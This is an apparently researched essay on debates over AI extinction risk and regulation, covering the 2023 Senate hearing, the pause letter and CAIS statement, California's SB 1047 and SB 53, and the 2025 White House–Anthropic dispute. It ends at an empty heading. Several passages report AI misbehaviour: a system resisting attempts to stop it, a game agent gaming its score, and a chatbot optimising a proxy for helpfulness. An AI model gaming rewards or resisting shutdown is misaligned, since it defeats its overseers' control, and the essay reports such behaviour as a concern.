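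Altman was slow to say what he feared most. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs. After Marcus pointed out that he had not named his worst fear, Altman said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". He did not mention extinction, although he signed a statement about it two weeks later. Marcus also told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious in person.

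Senator Josh Hawley described FLI's letter as a call to halt all AI development. Marcus, who had signed it, corrected him, saying that it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. But Marcus also said that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He would rather stop companies from releasing systems to 100 million people without outside review than stop them from training new ones. The number of signatures therefore overstates support for the pause itself.

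Altman rejected the pause and said that audits and safety standards mattered, "not a calendar-clock pause". He asked what companies would do when the six months were over, a fair question because FLI had not said how the pause would end. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so for the next six months. This was close to what FLI had asked of OpenAI, but it came without any commitment or outside check.

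The following week, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the proposed EU AI law. He withdrew the remark within days. The remark suggests that his support for regulation depended a good deal on the details, as it does for most companies.

### The one-sentence statement

The *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, is 22 words long. Its signatories agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS wanted to make it easier to raise such concerns and to show experts how many of their colleagues shared them.

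Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the statement had more than 350 signatories on the day of publication. They included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible. No leader of Meta had signed.

So many people could sign the extinction statement because it commits them to very little. It contains no probability, date or policy. A person who wanted an immediate ban could sign it, and so could an executive who planned to train a larger model. The statement is good evidence that many experts took the risk seriously, but readers can learn little from it about what those experts thought anyone should do. It also does badly on the test of openness, because it doesn't specify what would persuade a signatory that the risk had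 become small.

The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. That may explain why some of the executives signed, but it is a poor explanation for Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers, and a worse one for the professors on the list who study pandemics and climate science. A stronger complaint against the executives is that they signed and changed nothing, which was a reason to ask them for commitments.

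### The replies

FLI had cited the 2021 paper "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence that AI poses profound risks. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, did not welcome the citation. In a reply published by the DAIR Institute (2023), they agreed with some of FLI's proposals, such as watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They accused FLI of addressing none of the harms that AI was already causing: worker exploitation, data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. They also argued that people such as gig workers, artists and migrants should have a say, because AI systems affect them most.

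The reply is right that FLI left out labour and data. But "none" is too strong, because FLI had asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda. FLI had also written that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions, a line that Bender and her co-authors quoted with approval.

They also tied FLI to longtermism, roughly the view that the distant future matters enormously, and to a vision of "radically enhanced posthumans" colonising space. Neither Bengio nor Marcus would have recognised that as a reason for signing. Mitchell made a similar point about motives in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that the letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters. The four authors said that academics who enjoy an "AI summer" depend largely on Silicon Valley money. If such financial ties are relevant, so is Mitchell's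 employment at Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models.

Part of the exchange was productive. Mitchell told Reuters that the meaning of "more powerful than GPT-4" was unclear, and FLI suggested measuring this by the computing power used in training. FLI also listed discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers among its concerns, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act.

Andreessen (2023) answered the warnings on 6 June with an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. According to Shin (2023), he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Andreessen borrowed a distinction from Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they could make money selling illegal drink. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he called people spreading a moral panic about AI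 "Baptists" and those taking advantage of it "bootleggers". By bootleggers he mainly meant company heads who wanted regulation to protect them from start-ups and open-source rivals.

This distinction is useful because a sincere campaign may produce a law that serves somebody else's interests. Andreessen also asked what the testable hypothesis was and how anyone would know that danger was near. The advocates should have answered these questions, but neither FLI nor CAIS had done so.

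Andreessen was much less fair about what the "Baptists" believed. He dismissed the idea that software would "spring to life" and decide to murder people, but few AI researchers who worry about extinction think a machine has to be alive or malicious to cause it. They worry that a very capable system could pursue a badly chosen goal and resist attempts to stop it. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen also called the Baptists' position "a conspiracy theory about math and code", accused them of calling for violence, and said he would therefore question their motives. The accusation of violence probably referred to Yudkowsky, who had written in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. Most signatories had not proposed this. Andreessen also had a financial interest himself, because he invests in AI start-ups that strict licensing might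 burden.

LeCun mostly argued about the technology. He said he disagreed with the letter's premise, and in response to the CAIS statement he wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks because it did not exist. He thought it was too early to discuss how to make superhuman AI safe before anyone had a basic design for AI as clever as a dog. He defended his view that June in the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto.

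LeCun's reply does well on two of the tests, because he addressed the claim and named a milestone that would make the discussion timely. He worked for Meta, which released its models for others to download and had reason to oppose licensing, but readers could judge his argument without trusting him. The argument's weakness is that people may need to start preparing before they have a design. An engineer cannot test a reactor that nobody has designed, but a government can train inspectors and pass laws in advance, and both take years. How much this matters depends on how long AI would take to go from "dog-level" to superhuman, and LeCun and the signatories had very different expectations about that.

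### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of the two texts objected that attention is limited, so time spent on extinction is time taken from people whom AI is already harming. *Nature* took this view in a June 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), which defends taking existential risk seriously, quotes the editors as calling for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

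*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the distraction argument into two steps: talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. Each step needs evidence. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction, rather than the worry causing the investment. More investment also need not reduce attention to present harms, which companies have reason to discuss because scandals damage their brands. The paper accepts, however, that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from those harms.

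The best direct test is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risk, while others read about immediate harms or AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

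Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If such headlines distract people, they should also have lowered the ratings for immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and some would appear to be confirmed by chance, so the p-values include a correction for this. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

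| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact, only just missed significance and did not recur in the larger third study. That study's unadjusted p-value implies a likely range of about −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a fall of 0.42 would be surprising there. The two studies also asked the question differently, since participants in the second rated one randomly chosen statement and those in the third rated them all. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was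 more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi's statement in the text that they found no consistent evidence of distraction is more accurate than their title.

The experiments measured how people responded to a few headlines on one occasion, so they can't show what months of coverage would do. More importantly, a participant can rate every problem highly, while a legislator, editor or funder has to choose among them. A committee with time for ten hearings on AI might give three to extinction and drop three on discrimination, even if no member had become less concerned about discrimination. Or the talk of extinction might be the reason it held ten hearings instead of four. To find out which happens, researchers would have to follow hearings, news coverage and grants over time.

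*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, still treats the effect on institutions as an open question. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can obscure documented harms.

The May 2023 hearing offers a little evidence against the claim that warnings about long-term risk distract from current harms. Seven weeks after the pause letter, senators spent most of their time on elections, copyright, privacy, jobs and children's safety. Marcus remarked that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk", and Altman thought it appropriate that they had concentrated on current risks. But this was only one hearing, and CAIS had not yet published its statement.

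### What governments did

No leading developer announced a pause, and Congress did not create a licensing agency. The warnings had more influence on speeches and new institutions. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the CAIS statement to the European Parliament. That November the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test such models. ChatGPT's success would have forced governments to pay attention to AI anyway, but the emphasis on catastrophe closely followed the warnings.

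Critics who focused on AI's present harms saw the summit as proof that attention was being drawn away from those harms. More than 100 organisations and individuals called it a missed opportunity and complained that it had left out the workers and communities most affected by AI. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, made a similar argument in London on the summit's first day, when she asked whether it was not existential for an elderly man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm.

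Biden's executive order, signed two days before the summit, suggests that attention to one kind of risk need not reduce attention to the other. The order set a reporting rule for very large models and also directed agencies to act on discrimination, privacy and the treatment of workers. When Trump revoked it in January 2025, safety advocates and critics of present harms both lost measures they had wanted.

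Both institutes continued under new names. In February 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute, and the government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias. The distraction argument would predict this change, although ministers justified it on grounds of national security rather than extinction. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its new remit put more weight on helping American companies compete.

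Altman's emphasis had also changed. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that regulation must not leave American AI "slowed down", Fortune (2025) reported. He had mentioned that danger in 2023, but as a caution about the licensing agency he was asking senators to create.

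## The fight over California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024

Congress passed no AI safety law after the hearings of 2023, and the argument moved to the states. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represents San Francisco in the California Senate, introduced Senate Bill 1047. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers, but it would not have created the licensing system that Altman had proposed nine months earlier. The state Senate passed it 32–1 in May. By July Wiener had compared the dispute to the gang war in *West Side Story*, and he told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". Both houses passed an amended version at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

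SB 1047 is an unusually good case for the accuracy test because anyone can check most claims about the bill against its text.

### What the bill required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

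The bill dealt only with "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from an AI system that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of similar gravity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

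Before training a covered model, a developer would have to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before release, it would have to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. An outside auditor would check compliance every year, a senior officer would sign a statement for the state's Attorney General, and the company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Employees and contractors could report violations or dangers to the state, and their employer could not stop or punish them.

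For a first violation, the Attorney General could ask a court for a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later violations up to 30 per cent. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

### What changed in August

Wiener made his largest amendments on 15 August, before the Assembly voted. The earlier column below is based on the 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The entry on lawsuits also draws on *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), in which Brookings, a Washington think tank, compared public claims with the bill.

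| Provision | July | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Compliance document | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no criminal penalty |
| Lawsuits | Possible before any harm | Penalties for developers only after harm or when a threat was imminent |
| Shutdown | "A covered model" | A covered model that the developer controls |
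| Fine-tuning | 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, plus a cost above $10 million |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division, under a board | The board, without the division |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* attributed the changes to Anthropic's proposals. Brookings considered the limit on lawsuits the most significant change and thought it greatly reduced the bill's power to protect the public. The final text restricts lawsuits a little less than this suggests, because it lists court orders as a separate remedy and does not make them depend on harm. "Reasonable care" probably required less of developers than "reasonable assurance", but judges have applied it for centuries, so companies would have understood it better.

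Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* complained that legislators had somewhat weakened SB 1047. They had also weakened a bill on discriminatory algorithms in the same round. If talk of catastrophe were drawing political effort away from present harms, one might expect SB 1047 to have fared better.

### The main claims

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, led the public campaign against SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz launched a website that gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives and warned that the bill would let China take the lead in AI, as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported. Y Combinator organised a letter from founders in under 48 hours and presented it as the voice of "Little Tech", according to *‘Little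 Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024).

Wiener (2024) answered Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied at length on 2 August. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work helped make modern image recognition possible, publicly opposed the bill the same week. She had recently founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz.

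| Claim | Who made it | Text at the time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Y Combinator | Perjury penalty for knowingly false certification | False |
| The bill would burden start-ups | Andreessen Horowitz | Duties only above very high computing thresholds | Mostly false about duties, fair about side effects |
| The "kill switch" would end open models | Li | Shutdown duty for "a covered model", but for copies only if the developer controlled them | Ambiguous text, exaggerated conclusion |
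| The bill was "light touch" | Wiener | No licence, but audits, certification and lawsuits before harm | Fair on licensing, wrong on lawsuits |
| Catastrophe could come quickly without it | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | AI "may" have the potential to create such threats | Unproven |

Y Combinator's warning to founders that they might go to jail is the clearest failure. Perjury in California requires stating something as true while knowing that it is false, so an executive who honestly underestimated a model would not have committed a crime. Andreessen Horowitz conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about this and made a better objection, which Y Combinator could have made instead. Officers would have to swear to vague judgements about risk, so their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, and the certificates would become less informative.

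Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that many start-ups had raised more than $100 million, but the bill counted the computing cost of a single model, not its developer's total funding. The firm also wrote that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". That was literally correct in August, since the July text set no dollar minimum for fine-tuning. But the text covered only fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and by the firm's own count, only three existing models had used that many in their entire training. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million, so the $10 million minimum added later would have exempted hardly anyone at the prices of the time.

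Andreessen Horowitz went further and claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The July text does not support this, because it placed the duties on "developers" and defined them by the same computing thresholds. The firm's concerns about side effects were better founded. A start-up that built its product on a large model could have lost access if a court ordered the developer to shut the model down. And because the computing used in training was growing about fourfold a year, more companies would have crossed the 10^26 threshold, though the $100 million minimum would still have protected small ones.

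Li argued that a developer cannot switch off an open model, which anyone can download, after releasing it. Wiener had written that an amendment made it "crystal clear" that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. The July definition of a shutdown was less clear, because it covered modified or copied models only if the developer controlled them but listed "a covered model" with no such limit. Wiener fixed this in August, which suggests that Li had found a real flaw in the drafting.

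Her larger conclusion does not follow from the flaw, since the bill would not have applied to any open model then available. But it could have made very capable open models harder to release. Brookings noted that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might decide that publishing a dangerous model without restrictions was careless. Supporters would say the bill was meant to discourage such releases.

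Li also complained that developers would have to "predict every possible use" of a model, and some researchers at Caltech called such a requirement virtually impossible. Under the July text, "reasonable assurance" did not mean full or practical certainty. The earlier *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) had made a similar complaint about a "limited duty exemption", saying it would require developers to guarantee before training that nobody could misuse their models. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* proposed deleting that exemption, and the July text no longer contained it.

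### The sponsor's own errors

Wiener was right that SB 1047 required no licence and banned no model because of its size. He also had a point that the large companies had already promised the White House they would test their models. The bill covered only a few of California's software companies, but it required yearly audits and a certificate under penalty of perjury, which was more than those companies had promised.

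Wiener was wrong about when the state could sue. In his letter, he assured the two firms that the Attorney General could do so only if a developer neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". According to Brookings, the bill at that point allowed lawsuits over negligent practices before any harm. Even the final version did not require a catastrophe, since a violation that injured one person or damaged property could lead to a penalty. Wiener made this error while asking opponents to respect the facts, and it is about as important as some of the errors he was correcting.

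Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz also disagreed about whether companies could avoid the bill by leaving California. Wiener said they could not, because it applied to anyone doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the text contained no such condition, and the bill's definition of a developer did not mention California. Wiener was probably relying on the ordinary reach of state law, but it would have been worth stating this in the bill.

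In other respects his letter was a good example of how to answer opponents. He quoted their claims, gave reasons against each one, conceded that fixed computing thresholds might age badly, and asked for better wording. He called the jail claim a "scare tactic", but he also explained why it was false. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, was less careful about motive. He showed that the campaign against the bill contained false statements, but a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. Y Combinator's founders also failed to make this distinction when they wrote about perjury.

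Supporters were less specific about the danger than about the law. After the veto, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, said in a California State Senate press release that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly" and called the decision a dangerous gamble. He gave no date or probability. Wiener accepted in his letter that, on current evidence, many models below the threshold could not cause critical harm, and that no publicly released model was above it. But the case for the bill did not depend on catastrophe being near, because a government can reasonably require safety tests for a distant or unlikely danger if the harm would be great and the tests cost little by comparison.

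### How each side polled the public

The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked Californians about a bill that would make companies test advanced AI and hold them liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Support was 59 per cent in July and 70 per cent in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against. The Chamber told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency to determine how companies could develop AI, would fine small start-ups tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed bureaucrats, and might lead businesses to take jobs out of California.

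The Chamber's wording misdescribed the bill. Only a developer that had spent a very large sum on computing could face a fine of that size, and few people would call such a company a small start-up. The institute's question was closer to the bill's text but mentioned no costs, and hardly anyone opposes "appropriate" precautions. Support differed by 42 percentage points between the Chamber's poll and the institute's last one. Some of that gap may reflect different samples and dates. To isolate the effect of the wording, a pollster would have to split one sample randomly in half and ask each half one of the two questions.

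Both results probably reflect the questions more than settled opinion on SB 1047, because few respondents can have known what was in the bill. Politicians could still quote whichever figure suited them.

### OpenAI and Anthropic take different approaches

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that rules for the most capable models should be left to the federal government because those models affect national security. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. Lovely also found few arguments about the bill in the letter, and noted that Kwon cited the opposition of Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and other members of Congress. Pelosi had herself cited Li. A claim repeated by several respected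 people can look like a consensus even if none of them has added evidence.

Anthropic wrote to legislators in July that it would support SB 1047 if they amended it. It objected to letting the state sue and penalize companies for their safety practices before any harm had occurred, because nobody yet knew which practices worked best, and preferred to hold companies responsible for the results. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in this change, since it would have been one of the few companies subject to such lawsuits. After Wiener accepted many of its proposals, Amodei told Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain.

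Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. Musk supported it, although it would have covered xAI.

Anthropic was the most open to evidence, because it named the changes that would alter its position and then altered it. OpenAI gave Wiener nothing comparable to negotiate over, because it objected to a state regulating the subject at all. Amending the bill could not resolve that objection, though it may have been sincere.

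### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wrote that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

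The first objection is serious, and Oldenburg and Papyshev made a related complaint about Biden's reporting rule. But it is an odd reason to have no law, since a law that misses some dangerous models may still reduce the danger from others. The objection about basic functions is weaker, because the same large model can summarise emails for one customer and help another plan an attack, and its developer has to test it before knowing who the customers will be.

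Newsom did not repeat the claims about jail or small start-ups. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the view that the state had no role in national security, which had been central to OpenAI's letter. But two weeks before the veto, he had told a technology conference that he worried about the bill's effect on open-source developers. On the day of the veto, he enlisted AI experts, including Li, to help design better rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also reported this initiative.

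The false claims changed the bill. Brookings thought that misrepresentation had probably helped to remove the "reasonable assurance" standard, and Wiener gave up the perjury penalty while maintaining that opponents had misdescribed it. Losing that penalty may have made little practical difference, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury. Negotiation with Anthropic changed the bill more, because it altered when the state could act. Opposition in the state Senate still grew from one vote in May to nine in August, and Wiener's concessions did not satisfy Newsom. The public record does not show how much the campaign against the bill influenced Newsom, because he may have shared the opponents' general worry about innovation without believing their specific claims.

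### SB 53 and the laws of 2026

Newsom's experts became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose proposals shaped Wiener's next bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

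SB 53's revenue threshold addressed the complaint about start-ups. Wiener also left out the shutdown duty, the yearly audits and the ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. The article *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* explains SB 53's greater popularity partly by saying that SB 1047 would have made companies liable for "any harms" their models caused. That is another overstatement, because SB 1047's penalties depended on a violation of the law, but this writer had no evident wish to defeat the bill.

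Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI did not and told Newsom that AI companies should have to follow only federal standards. Andreessen Horowitz suggested that some California AI bills might violate the Constitution's limit on state interference with interstate commerce, an argument it had already made against SB 1047.

In 2026 California added SB 813, a law on independent verification organisations. The Assembly passed it by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, and LegiScan's *CA SB813* lists it as enacted. Under the earlier Senate version, panels of experts, academics and officials would write voluntary safety standards and certify developers that met them, according to the California State Senate's *CA Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*. Developers have less reason to oppose a voluntary scheme, but careless ones can stay out of it.

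In Illinois the dispute was over liability. According to Platformer's April 2026 column *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, OpenAI backed a bill there that would protect a developer from liability for serious harm if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. Under SB 1047, liability would have depended on whether the developer took reasonable care. Under the Illinois bill, a developer that had published its reports could carelessly cause serious harm and still escape liability.

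### Do companies oppose every rule they would have to follow?

Platformer argued that OpenAI calls for democratic oversight but has fought it "at every turn". The column cited OpenAI's lobbying against SB 1047, its lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act, its support for the Illinois bill, and its subpoena to a supporter of SB 53. The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Two former OpenAI employees had made the same complaint in August 2024, when they wrote that Altman kept asking for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed.

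OpenAI replied that they had misrepresented its position. It said it wanted federal rules because different requirements in each state would be costly to follow and might conflict. A company can want regulation and oppose a particular bill without being hypocritical, just as a person can favour taxes and object to a badly designed one.

Altman's 2023 Senate testimony makes this reply harder to accept. SB 1047 contained safety tests, outside audits and a computing threshold, much as he had suggested, but not the licence he had also proposed, which would have let officials block his products. The main difference was that California, rather than the federal government, would enforce it. That might justify opposition if a comparable federal law were close, but Congress had none ready to pass. The three federal bills that OpenAI endorsed in the summer of 2024 dealt with a government safety institute,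 AI education and research computing, and none would have required a company to test a model.

The charge does not fit every developer or investor. Andreessen Horowitz had never asked for rules of this kind, so its opposition was at least consistent. Anthropic negotiated over SB 1047 and supported SB 53, but it was already publishing a safety policy much like the one SB 53 requires. The law therefore required little change from Anthropic and made its competitors do what it was already doing.

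## Accusing critics of hidden motives: the White House, Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2025

About two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic, the only major developer that had supported the law, of frightening the public to shape regulation to its advantage. A few days earlier, a lawyer at a nonprofit with three full-time employees had accused OpenAI of using its court battle with Elon Musk to intimidate people who had worked on the same law. OpenAI replied that it had wanted to know whether a competitor was backing them. Everyone involved made claims about their opponents' motives, but few offered much evidence.

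### Clark's essay

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and a former technology journalist, gave a speech at a conference in Berkeley and published it in his newsletter on 13 October 2025. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) argues that more computing power has kept producing abilities nobody designed. Clark sees no technical obstacle ahead. He thinks developers grow AI systems more than they build them, in that they set up the right conditions and the result is too complex for them to explain or predict fully.

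Clark fears that such systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. In 2016, when he and Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they described a program that played a boat-racing game by circling through the same target, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. Clark thinks a chatbot trained to be "helpful" has the same problem, because training can reward only a rough stand-in for what people want. He adds that AI systems already write some of the code for their successors, and that he cannot rule out a future system wanting a say in its own design.

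His requests are fairly modest. He wants developers to listen more to labour groups, religious leaders and the wider public, and he wants the public to force companies to disclose what they know. He thinks people worried about jobs should demand economic data, and people worried about children or mental health should demand monitoring.

Clark's essay compares humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds real creatures instead of a pile of clothes. This central metaphor is weaker than the essay's argument, because a machine can be unpredictable without being a creature. Clark writes in a preamble that his case does not depend on whether AI is self-aware, yet he later claims that systems are increasingly self-aware and will "surely" come to think about how they might want to be designed. The fact that nobody fully understands these systems is not enough to support that prediction.

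Clark also attributes motives to people who disagree with him, writing that many "desperately want to believe" AI is only a tool and that some are spending huge sums to persuade everyone else. He describes technology pessimists as people who think AGI is impossible, which leaves out those who think it is possible but distant, or who expect current methods to fail.

### Sacks, Amodei and Hoffman

Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Others soon joined in, and Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported much of the exchange. It is easier to judge with the arguments and the accusations set apart:

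| Speaker | What he argued | What he imputed |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | Developers do not fully understand their systems, so the public should make them disclose more | People who see only a tool are deceiving themselves, and some pay to spread that view |
| Sacks | A patchwork of state rules hurts start-ups and could cost America its lead over China | Anthropic spreads fear to capture regulation |
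| Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI | Too much regulation could cede the field to China | Safety groups resent their lost influence and use California to "sneak in" national rules |
| Reid Hoffman, an investor in Anthropic | Anthropic and some others are trying to deploy AI safely | Some other laboratories choose to disregard safety |

Sacks's argument about state laws doesn't depend on his theory about Anthropic's motives. Fifty sets of rules could burden a start-up even if everyone who proposed them was sincere. His theory also fits SB 53 badly, because the law's revenue threshold exempts start-ups from its heaviest duties. But Anthropic had opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, and without such a ban, another state could pass a law that did not exempt small companies. Sacks could reasonably have objected to Anthropic's policy on those grounds without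 mentioning motives.

Albergotti (2025) explained in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that AI can help with scientific discovery but still fail at simple tasks, so most work will need human supervision for the foreseeable future. Sacks takes this to mean that the predictions of catastrophe were wrong and that competition is producing gradual improvement. Clark disagrees because he thinks AI may learn to improve itself, after which progress would no longer be gradual. Evidence could settle much of that disagreement. Albergotti himself thought that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

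Amodei gave Anthropic's fullest answer on 21 October. He wrote that he wanted to correct "inaccurate claims" about the company's policies, and he addressed the charge by citing SB 53's revenue threshold as protection for start-ups. He also said he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance that AI should do more good things, such as curing diseases, and fewer harmful ones. Hardly anyone would disagree, so the statement has little bearing on regulation, but it did place the vice-president on Anthropic's side against a colleague.

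Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that Greylock had invested in it. His post also praised Microsoft, on whose board he sat, and criticised unnamed laboratories whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist", presumably meaning Musk's company xAI. Sacks answered by calling Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and Musk endorsed Sacks in one word. Neither man addressed what Hoffman had said about safety. Sacks had himself co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, so by his own standard people could have dismissed his opposition to state laws as self-interest.

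Liron Shapira, a safety advocate whom Albergotti quotes, made a better criticism of Anthropic, because it was about what the company does and how others respond and didn't require guessing anyone's private thoughts. He accepted that Anthropic's employees are genuinely concerned but called its mission hypocritical, because the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can work on. He argued that if Anthropic builds AI, everyone else feels entitled to build it too. Rob Miles, who was debating him, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem but that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

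The exchange changed few minds in the White House. In December, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, a policy Sacks had wanted before he read Clark's essay.

### What OpenAI demanded from its critics

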